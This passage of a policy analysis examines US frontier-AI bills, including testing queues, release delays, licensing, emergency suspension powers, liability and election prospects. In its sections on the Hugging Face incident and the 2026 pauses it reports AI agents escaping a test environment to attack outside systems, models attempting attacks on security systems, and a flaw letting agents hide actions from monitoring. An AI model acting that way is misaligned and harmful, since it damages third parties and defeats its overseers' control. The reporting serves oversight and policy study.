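Fifty testers at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $15 million a year. The department could probably find that much in its existing budget if the Secretary made it a priority. Hiring would be harder, because few people both understand frontier models well enough to test them and hold a clearance, and the companies whose models they would test can pay them much more. Somebody who needs a new clearance may wait months before starting classified work.

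### How a queue delays a release that nobody has refused

If the law makes developers wait for their test results, a shortage of testers can delay a model that no official objects to. Suppose three companies submit models in the same week, and the government's only team tests them one at a time, taking 30 days for each. The first company gets its results on day 30, but the third waits until day 90.

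The line can be long even when the team has enough time for all the work. If n models arrive each year at random times and each test takes S days, the team is busy for a fraction ρ of the year, and the average wait before a test begins is

W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ = nS / 365

For one team that takes 30 days per model, the formula gives:

| Models submitted each year | Share of the year the team is busy | Average wait before testing starts |
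|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49% | 15 days |
| 9 | 74% | 43 days |
| 11 | 90% | 141 days |
| 13 or more | More than 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait rises so steeply because a team with nothing to test in March cannot use that time to test three models that arrive in April. Developers often hurry to answer a rival's release, so real launches may bunch together more than the formula assumes, which would lengthen the waits.

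Spare capacity therefore greatly shortens waits. With 11 models a year, a second team would cut the average wait from 141 days to about four. An agency that kept a single team busy 90 percent of the time would save a few million dollars but delay developers by months.

Under the 2025 bill, the wait for testing would depend heavily on the number of covered models. Epoch AI's central projection implies about 57 new ones a year from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. At 30 days per model, the department would need five teams to keep up and more to keep the queue short. The queue would delay every release under the broader reading of "participate", but only the department's reports under the narrower one.

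If the 2023 framework licensed companies, the queue would be longest at the start, because all the existing developers would apply as soon as the law took effect. With ten applicants and a single team that needed 30 days for each, the last company would wait 270 days for its review to begin. That wait would interrupt its work unless Congress let companies keep operating while their applications were pending. After that, the team would review only new companies and renewals. If the framework instead required a permit for each model, the queue would grow with the industry.

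Executive Order 14409 instead limits the access period to 30 days. If the testers are busy for the first 20 days, they have 10 left for the new model. The developer can keep to its schedule, but the government may know very little about the model when it comes out. A deadline in either of the senators' proposals would have the same drawback unless Congress also paid for enough testers.

Officials would also have to decide which models to test first. If they tested models in the order submitted, developers would be tempted to submit unfinished ones to hold a place, and testers might have to repeat their work on the final versions. Letting officials choose the order would avoid some of that repetition and allow them to test the most dangerous models first. But they could also use that power to favor friendly companies and delay critics without having to refuse anyone.

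## Whether a check at release slows training

The 2025 bill's ban begins when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. While waiting for the Department of Energy, a company could therefore use the finished model in-house, keep selling its older ones and start training a successor. The opposing argument is that a late release costs the developer revenue, feedback from users and investors' confidence, and that the next model suffers for it. The two sides disagree about how much of each wait carries over to the next training run. If every release waits d days, and a share s of that wait also postpones the next run, then

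delay of the nth model = d × (1 + s × (n − 1))

With a 60-day wait, the sixth model is 90 days late even if s is only 0.1.

### What developers do with unreleased models

A developer can keep training new models without releasing the earlier ones, as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. At the time, Anthropic had three recent models that it had not released. It had finished training one in July, another in August or September and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

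Employees were already using these models in their research. In informal polls, those with access to the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

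Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and at that point it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on the company's benchmark index at nearly twice the earlier rate since October 2025 (1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI.

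These figures are uncertain. Lorica pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

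At 1.9 times the old rate, a developer would make as much progress during a 60-day wait as it used to make in 114 days. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 gives 78 to 180 days. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of the speed-up, it accounts for about 43 of the 54 extra days' worth of progress in the central case. The model waiting for release would contribute only part of that, since employees would also have the company's older models, but a check at release would not reduce the contribution of either.

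### How a late release could affect the next run

Revenue is the most obvious connection. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Its sales did not come close to covering its costs, so it depended on investors to pay for training. A developer also keeps its income from older models during a wait and loses only what the new one would have added. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. If a new model would have raised that by 10 percent, a 60-day wait would cost

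60 × 0.10 × $65 billion / 365 ≈ $1.1 billion

A loss of $1.1 billion is more than twice the estimated cost of Grok 4, the largest known training run. But Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, so it could absorb that loss and still start its next run on time. A developer with little cash and only one successful product might not be able to. Even a rich developer would eventually struggle if an authority kept blocking its models.

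A company that loses this much money depends more on investors than on sales. Some OpenAI investors were disappointed when its revenue grew by 18 percent in a quarter, 刘 reported, because they wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

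On 30 November, however, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next main training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused. Still, investors evidently did not abandon the company over a delay of several weeks. They might react worse to a review that held up one developer while its rivals kept releasing models.

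A late release also delays user feedback. This probably affects post-training more than the main training run, because customers' complaints and corrections show which of a model's behaviors need fixing. The developer's older models would still provide some feedback during the wait. Anthropic's unreleased models improved quickly without any public users, but METR cautioned that the company's index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Feedback is likely to matter more for work such as legal drafting, where the customer is often the best judge.

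A review could also take staff and chips away from training. OpenAI's experience with safeguards gives some idea of how much. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the monitoring OpenAI added to make its internal research safer used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring has to share the same chips, work that used to take 50 days takes 60. A check at release would not require this monitoring, though, and a delayed release might even free some chips for research, since the new model would not yet be serving customers.

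Finally, a developer that expects a regulator to object at release may change what it trains. If a regulator refused models that were too good at hacking, a company might leave hacking exercises out of training or spend longer on safeguards before finishing the model. OpenAI, acting under its own rules, slowed development of its Astra model until the right safeguards were ready, after tests in August suggested that the model might reach a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because those rules apply to development as well as release, the case does not show that a check at release alone would have had the same effect.

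The 2025 bill would give developers little reason to change their plans in this way, because it sets no result that a model must achieve. The only provision they could try to design around is its compute threshold, by staying below it. So for a large, well-funded developer, s is probably close to zero under the bill. It could be much higher under a license that the oversight body could refuse.

### What stopped during the pauses of 2026

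OpenAI and Anthropic held back training runs and releases several times in 2026 without a law requiring it.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Training: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
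| OpenAI | Release of Astra | "A certain number of weeks" | The training pause, then more safety work |
| Anthropic | Training: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Came after its models broke into outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
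| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Needed more time to meet safety criteria |
| Anthropic | Training: the main run of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident; better security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended, announced on 30 November | Safeguards against misuse needed improvement |

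The training pauses were partial. In August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, after the largest run had restarted.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended its September pause and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that it had restarted internal use of the models the same day.

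The August pause shows that a halt to training can delay a release. Altman first said that the pause would affect later models and that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon. Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had also delayed Astra.

None of the release holds clearly delayed a training run. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra on its planned date but had a successor on sale by mid-November. Anthropic held back both training and releases in November, but for separate reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the training delay to work on alignment and on protecting the model's weights from theft. The company's October prospectus had already mentioned that delay.

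Exame, citing Axios, reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside their laboratories, and that some of these models might never reach the public. A developer that never released its models would not trigger the 2025 bill's ban on deployment. It could go on improving them for years if it had another source of money.

Voluntary pauses are imperfect evidence of a law's effects, because companies choose when to start and end them. They are also hard to verify. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the new run begin. 刘 reported that some Chinese internet users suspected developers might cite safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. A six-week pause may also delay progress by less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*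 (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for part of the delay.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of both proposals because it did not depend on a release. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills internally when they escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune.

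OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, an official checking the product at release could have missed the danger, because the product had safeguards that the agents in the internal test were running without.

The 2025 bill's ban on deployment would not have applied, because OpenAI was using the agents internally. The evaluation program might have helped if the models were above the compute threshold. Its tests must collect data on loss of control, which the bill defines to include a system operating beyond the scope its operators intended.

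After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Government testers could have found the same tendency before the incident if they had thought to look for it. They could then have recommended better containment, but OpenAI could have ignored them. The bill would not have required the company to report the break-in either, though the department could have asked about it afterwards.

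The 2023 framework would have given regulators more ways to act. A licensed company would have needed a risk management program and a system for reporting incidents, and the oversight body could have threatened to withdraw the company's license. These measures would have helped before the break-in only if the statute applied risk management to internal tests as well as products. Incident reporting would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI did not know for a week what had happened.

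Both proposals could also create more opportunities for this kind of accident, because they encourage tests of dangerous abilities. A law that requires such tests should also require secure places to run them. Outside inspectors can help. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The framework's power to audit applicants comes fairly close to such a review, but unless Congress extended it, it would apply only when a company sought a license.

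### A license before training

The 2023 framework would delay training most directly if its license meant permission to begin a run. As with a release, the developer would wait only if the review took longer than the developer's own remaining preparation. A developer that applied 120 days before a planned run would lose no time to a 90-day review. If the oversight body required the final training plan and the developer could supply it only 30 days ahead, the run would start 60 days late. The reviewers would have no new model to test, so they would have to judge the plan, the company's security and the behavior of its earlier models.

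Such a delay would be harder to recover from than a late release. According to WPXI, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. A 60-day delay for every American developer would use up about a third of a six-month lead. Repeating the delay before every run would soon eliminate the lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too or smaller-scale research made up much of the lost time.

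Congress would also have to define a training run. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main run. OpenAI's pauses in August and September mostly affected reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a license required only for pretraining would have missed the stage that worried OpenAI most. If the license also covered reinforcement learning, regulators would have to review far more runs, including many small experiments.

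OpenAI now does a version of this itself. Its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier and requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe, whenever a model acts as an agent. Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. A federal office could not review individual experiments nearly this fast. More realistically, it could license the company's system of controls and inspect it periodically, which would again be a license for companies.

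Even a training license would leave a developer free to use an existing model to design the next one. Amodei (2026) addressed this gap in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without people. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, and said that Anthropic would start with 14 days. Anthropic's rule would exempt safety work. He also wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities.

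Anthropic finished its three unreleased models roughly one or two months apart. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could still have used each model to help build the next, but with a 90-day wait they would usually have been working one or two models behind the newest. The effect would depend on how the company separated safety research from capabilities research, since many techniques serve both.

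Other critics consider these measures too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than any plausible wait for release approval. A blogger was skeptical of testing because the major developers already test their models before release and such tests may lack enforcement (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

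Neither senators' proposal includes a waiting period for internal use. But the 2025 bill would require the Secretary of Energy to report to Congress on models' "automated AI development capabilities" and to propose ways to continuously monitor how developers use AI hardware. Congress could use that information to write a rule that applied before release, but the bill would not impose one.

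## Whether the 2025 bill would lead to licensing

The bill contains no licensing requirement, but its evaluation program would help Congress write a permanent law as well as test models. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight of advanced AI, including recommended licensing requirements.

### The 360-day plan

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Secretary's plan would summarize the test results, including any signs that models could copy themselves or deceive their operators. It would have to recommend "licensing requirements", along with standards grounded in the test evidence, ways of certifying systems and a structure for overseeing developers. It would also have to propose ways to monitor AI hardware automatically and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight might need.

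Because the plan "shall" recommend licensing requirements, a Secretary who opposed licensing could not leave them out. But the bill does not specify how strict they must be. A license granted automatically to every developer who filed a form would arguably satisfy the wording. At the other extreme, the Secretary could recommend an independent agency with power to refuse licenses. That would revive the 2023 framework and add the threshold, deadline and standard for refusal missing from the original one-page document.

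The bill leaves nationalization to the program's separate work on superintelligence and does not list it among the plan's contents. However, the plan must include options for "scenarios of imminent concern", and a Secretary could make nationalization one of them.

The first plan would be based on limited evidence. The department would have up to 90 days to set up the program, which could leave only 270 days for testing and writing. At 30 days per model, one team could test at most nine models in that time. The Secretary would then have to update the plan at least once a year, so Congress would get about six updates before the program ended.

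The 2025 bill would not require Congress to act on the plan or even hold a hearing on it, and licensing would begin only if a new statute were enacted. By contrast, under the 1990 law on closing military bases, a commission's list of closures took effect unless Congress voted it down.

### A first step or a substitute

Evaluation would probably make licensing easier. A licensing law needs a standard for refusal, and test results would show Congress which models a proposed standard would block. Suppose the department tested 20 models and found that two could help a novice make a pathogen, while 15 could find serious flaws in software. Congress would then know that a rule against the first ability would have stopped far fewer releases than a rule against the second. In 2023 nobody could have given Congress such figures. The program would also leave the government with trained testers and secure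 computers that a licensing office could use.

The seven-year limit puts some pressure on Congress, which would eventually have to renew the program, replace it or let it expire. A licensing bill could be one of the choices.

On the other hand, a legislator who disliked licensing could vote for the 2025 bill and then ask everyone to wait for the data. That position would fit the bill's stated purpose of having regulatory decisions made "on the basis of empirical testing". Annual updates could prolong the wait, because another report would always be coming. The Secretary who wrote the plan would also answer to the president, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation.

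Congress's recent record gives this view some support. The Senate's bipartisan AI working group published its recommendations in 2024, and two years later Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV, a Florida television station. If senators did not act on a report by their own colleagues, they may not act on one from the Department of Energy. But the working group had no test results to present, and a finding that a particular model could help terrorists would be much harder to ignore.

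The argument that evaluation would replace licensing holds only if Congress would otherwise pass a licensing law, and it has not come close to doing so in the three years since the 2023 framework. The 2025 bill is more likely to postpone the narrower powers that lawmakers proposed in 2026, most of which would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring approval for every other model.

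### Powers in the 2026 proposals

| Proposal | What the government could control | Who decides | Standard for stopping a model | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill | Release, if the developer does not comply | No official approves releases | No test result required | None for testing |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Access before release | The National Security Agency (NSA) receives the model | None described | Access at least 21 days before release |
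| FRONTIER Act | Development, release and internal use | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order up to 45 days; final order 90 days, renewable |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Release | The government, subject to a court challenge | Model judged unsafe | No text published |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | None described |
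| Sanders–Casar bill | Development and release | A new Department of AI | Rules that the department would write, plus a ban on superintelligence | Pause until the rules are ready |

Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 is the closest to the 2025 bill. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, a tenth of the 2025 bill's minimum. A July draft from Warner, apparently of the same bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks, so, as with the 2023 framework, it would be hard to tell before training which models are covered. A Republican objection stopped a Warner bill in September, but that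 was apparently a different bill.

S. 5061's fixed notice period would limit the delay to 21 days, however slowly the NSA worked, and a developer with three weeks of its own preparation left would lose no time. But if the NSA found something alarming on day 20, it would need some other law to stop the release. The 2025 bill sets no limit on the delay if "participate" means completing the tests.

The FRONTIER Act includes such a power. The bill looks like a separate version of the section on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would have required large developers to publish their safety procedures and would have overridden state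 laws on AI development for three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the latter in a text dated 22 July, both set the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion, and both use the defined term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of developers. A licensed outside auditor would assess the safety measures of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

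The bill sets deadlines for each step:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an urgent case, the notice can come afterwards.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
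4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new written finding that the risk is still imminent.

A model could therefore be unavailable for up to 135 days before the first renewal. For most of the first 45 days, the developer could ask a court to review the order only on constitutional grounds. Few developers would face such a long suspension. If the Secretary suspended one model in 50 for the full 135 days, the average delay would be 135 / 50 = 2.7 days per model. A compulsory 30-day wait, by contrast, would delay every developer that had finished its own work.

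The FRONTIER Act also fixes several problems in the 2025 bill. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definition of "deploy" excludes access for outside testers. An emergency order suspending a model would normally also cover later models trained substantially on that model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling a smaller model.

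Another provision responds to the kind of confusion that followed the suspension of Fable 5. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an agency that claimed a less serious danger could argue that the provision did not apply and use export controls instead. The government could then have more freedom to restrict a mildly dangerous model than a very dangerous one.

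#### Who has to go to court

In the Senate talks, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a more general power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the proposal would let the government stop certain models it judged unsafe and let a company challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

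Anthropic, whose models the government had taken off the market in June, drafted its own bill. It would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before stopping a model, and would bar every other agency from suspending one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet a casualty or damage threshold like the FRONTIER Act's.

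If the court took 60 days to decide, the Senate negotiators' approach would keep the model off the market for that time, even if the company won. Anthropic's approach would let the company keep selling it until the ruling, unless the judge ordered an early halt. The negotiators' approach is safer if the model is dangerous, while Anthropic's protects companies from weak or politically motivated accusations, which Anthropic had reason to worry about.

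Baker Botts pointed out that no reported incident at a leading laboratory had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government might still have been able to use the power, because the test in the draft is whether a disaster is likely soon, even if none has happened yet.

#### A pause before approval

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that companies would also need authorization to develop them. The bill would therefore create a full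 licensing system, and it would certainly delay training. If the department took 18 months to hire staff and write the rules, every covered training run would have to wait until then.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, and individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The 2025 bill uses similar words, but also requires the system to act autonomously for long periods and to be potentially able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. The Sanders–Casar definition is broader, so it might cover models much closer to those already on sale.

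Of these proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill would make developers get permission for every model. So if the 2025 bill did lead to a stronger law, an emergency power to stop particular models currently looks more likely than a return to the 2023 license. The Commerce Department would probably make the decision instead of the Department of Energy, since the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on Commerce, which already has the testing office CAISI.

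### Hawley's turn to liability

In the September letter reported by Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on compulsory testing. Two weeks later, Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that he was also introducing legislation on liability. MeriTalk reported that companies would be liable for harm done by AI agents they had designed recklessly, and users would be liable if they deployed agents recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

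Hawley later joined Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act. Crowell & Moring described it as creating a right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. The 2023 framework combined licensing and liability. Hawley has now put testing and liability in separate bills, and neither includes licensing.

Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models". Liability has advantages over a review before release, because it creates no queue and can cover dangers that no tester thought to look for. It also applies to internal use, unlike the 2025 bill's ban on deployment. A suitable liability law would have let Hugging Face sue over the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, though it might have had to prove recklessness.

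Liability works less well against a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A developer that considers only its own costs will pay for a safety measure if

c < Δ × w × min(H, A)

where c is the cost of the measure, Δ is the amount by which it lowers the chance of the disaster, w is the probability that victims sue and win, H is the harm, and A is the most the company can pay. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion in harm, the company can pay $20 billion, victims have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a repair would make the disaster one percentage point less likely. The repair is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company. If it costs $300 million, the company will not make it, although it should. A regulator with the power to refuse could insist.

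So liability is a poor replacement for prior review for the worst dangers, but the two could work well together. To prove recklessness, a victim usually has to show that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Under the 2025 bill, a developer that released its model despite a damning report from the department would be in a weak position if someone later sued. It would therefore have good reason to fix the problem first, which might delay the launch by several weeks even though no official could forbid it.

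A favorable report could also help a company defend itself in court, so a cautious developer might wait for one. The main obstacle is secrecy, since some of the tests would be classified and victims might never learn what the department had told the company. If Congress wants liability and evaluation to support each other, it should decide in advance when a court may see the reports.

### Prospects after the 2026 election

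The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. He had already canceled a session scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

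The same day, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives, who signed the "White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding", but MeriTalk reported that its commitments were voluntary. The accord gives officials no new power to stop a release, but it may make a statute harder to pass, because opponents can now argue that companies have already promised to behave responsibly. The next day Hawley, unimpressed by the industry's proposals, rejected the idea of letting companies cooperate under an antitrust exemption or write their own regulations.

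Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass an AI bill in the House without Republican help, but in the Senate they would need up to four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

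A veto would be much harder to overcome. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Cruz has said that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, but agreement on a broad goal would not mean that 11 Republican senators would vote against the president. A licensing bill would face the worst odds, while a testing bill might do better because the administration already runs voluntary reviews of models and could present the law as confirming its own policy.

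Democrats have not agreed on which bill to advance. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and override only state laws that are less strict. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally become chair of the committee, which would probably receive the 2025 bill if it were reintroduced. Some Democrats want a new AI committee instead, but several incoming committee leaders are trying to protect their authority over AI.

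The year-end defense bill is the most obvious chance for AI legislation before January, but the provisions Lau and colleagues listed as candidates for it concern chip exports. If the 2025 bill lapses in January, Hawley and Blumenthal will lose little progress by reintroducing it, because no committee has acted on it. The evaluation program could also return inside a larger bill, as in Senator Blackburn's draft.

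Even if the bill became law as early as 1 July 2027, the first plan would not be due until 25 June 2028, during a presidential campaign. Congress would then have about six months before its term ended to turn the plan into legislation, which Trump could still veto. Unless he changed his mind or a serious incident changed votes in Congress, a license based on the plan would probably have to wait for the next president in 2029.

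## Both designs applied to actual model releases

The dates of real releases show how much room a government test would have had. If a release must wait for testing to finish, then

release delay = max(0, A + T − R)

where A is the date on which testers get access to the model, T is the number of days they take, and R is the planned release date. With 30 days of testing, a developer that gives access 20 days before its planned release loses 10 days. A developer that gives access 30 days before loses none. Without a duty to wait, the delay is zero.

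If an authority rejects a model once and the developer needs F days to fix it and have it retested, the delay becomes max(0, A + T + F − R).

GPT-5.6 allows a rough check of the formula because its planned launch date, 26 June 2026, is public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. CAISI's additional tests ended about 11 days after the planned date, so the formula gives an 11-day delay. The public waited 13 days because OpenAI launched two days after the reported approval.

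R is private for most models, but the actual release date can stand in for it. Because that date already includes any time the developer spent on its own safety work or on a voluntary government review, the result is only the extra delay a law would have caused. This estimate may still be too high, since a developer expecting a compulsory test would probably hand over its model earlier.

### If the 2025 bill had become law at once

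If the 2025 bill had become law on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it, the Senate text would have required the evaluation program by 28 December 2025 and the plan for permanent oversight, including licensing recommendations, by 24 September 2026. No bill moves that fast, but assuming so gives the law its best chance of affecting the models that followed.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so both models came out after the assumed enactment but before the program had to exist. Neither company has published the model's training compute. If both models exceeded the threshold, the delay in days would have depended on how the courts handled the start-up gap:

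| Reading | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin when the program opens | 0 | 0 |
| The ban applies at once, and joining the program lifts it | 40 | 34 |
| The ban applies at once, and a 30-day test must also finish | 70 | 64 |

The last two rows assume that the department opened the program on the final permitted day. The last row also assumes that it could test both models at the same time. If it had only one team, and that team tested Gemini 3 Pro first, Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 94 days late.

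The first row is the most likely, but neither company could have been sure of that in November. If both had launched on schedule and later lost in court, Google would have owed at least $40 million for the days before the program opened, and Anthropic at least $34 million. Google could easily have afforded that.

The plan for licensing would have come too late to affect any release considered here. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, three weeks before the plan was due.

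### If the framework had become law at the end of 2023

Assuming a finished law by 31 December 2023 is generous, since Blumenthal hoped only for a detailed proposal by then, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework gives no timetable for creating the oversight body, according to the plain-text copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

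The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a useful comparison because Congress created it to regulate an industry that was already operating. President Obama signed the law on 21 July 2010. The bureau opened exactly a year later, but Senate Republicans blocked its first nominee for director, and without a director it could not fully use its powers over nonbank lenders. Obama installed Richard Cordray during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012. A year later, the bureau issued its main rule on borrowers' ability to repay their mortgages, which took effect in January 2014.

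If the AI oversight body had taken equally long over each step, it would have followed this calendar:

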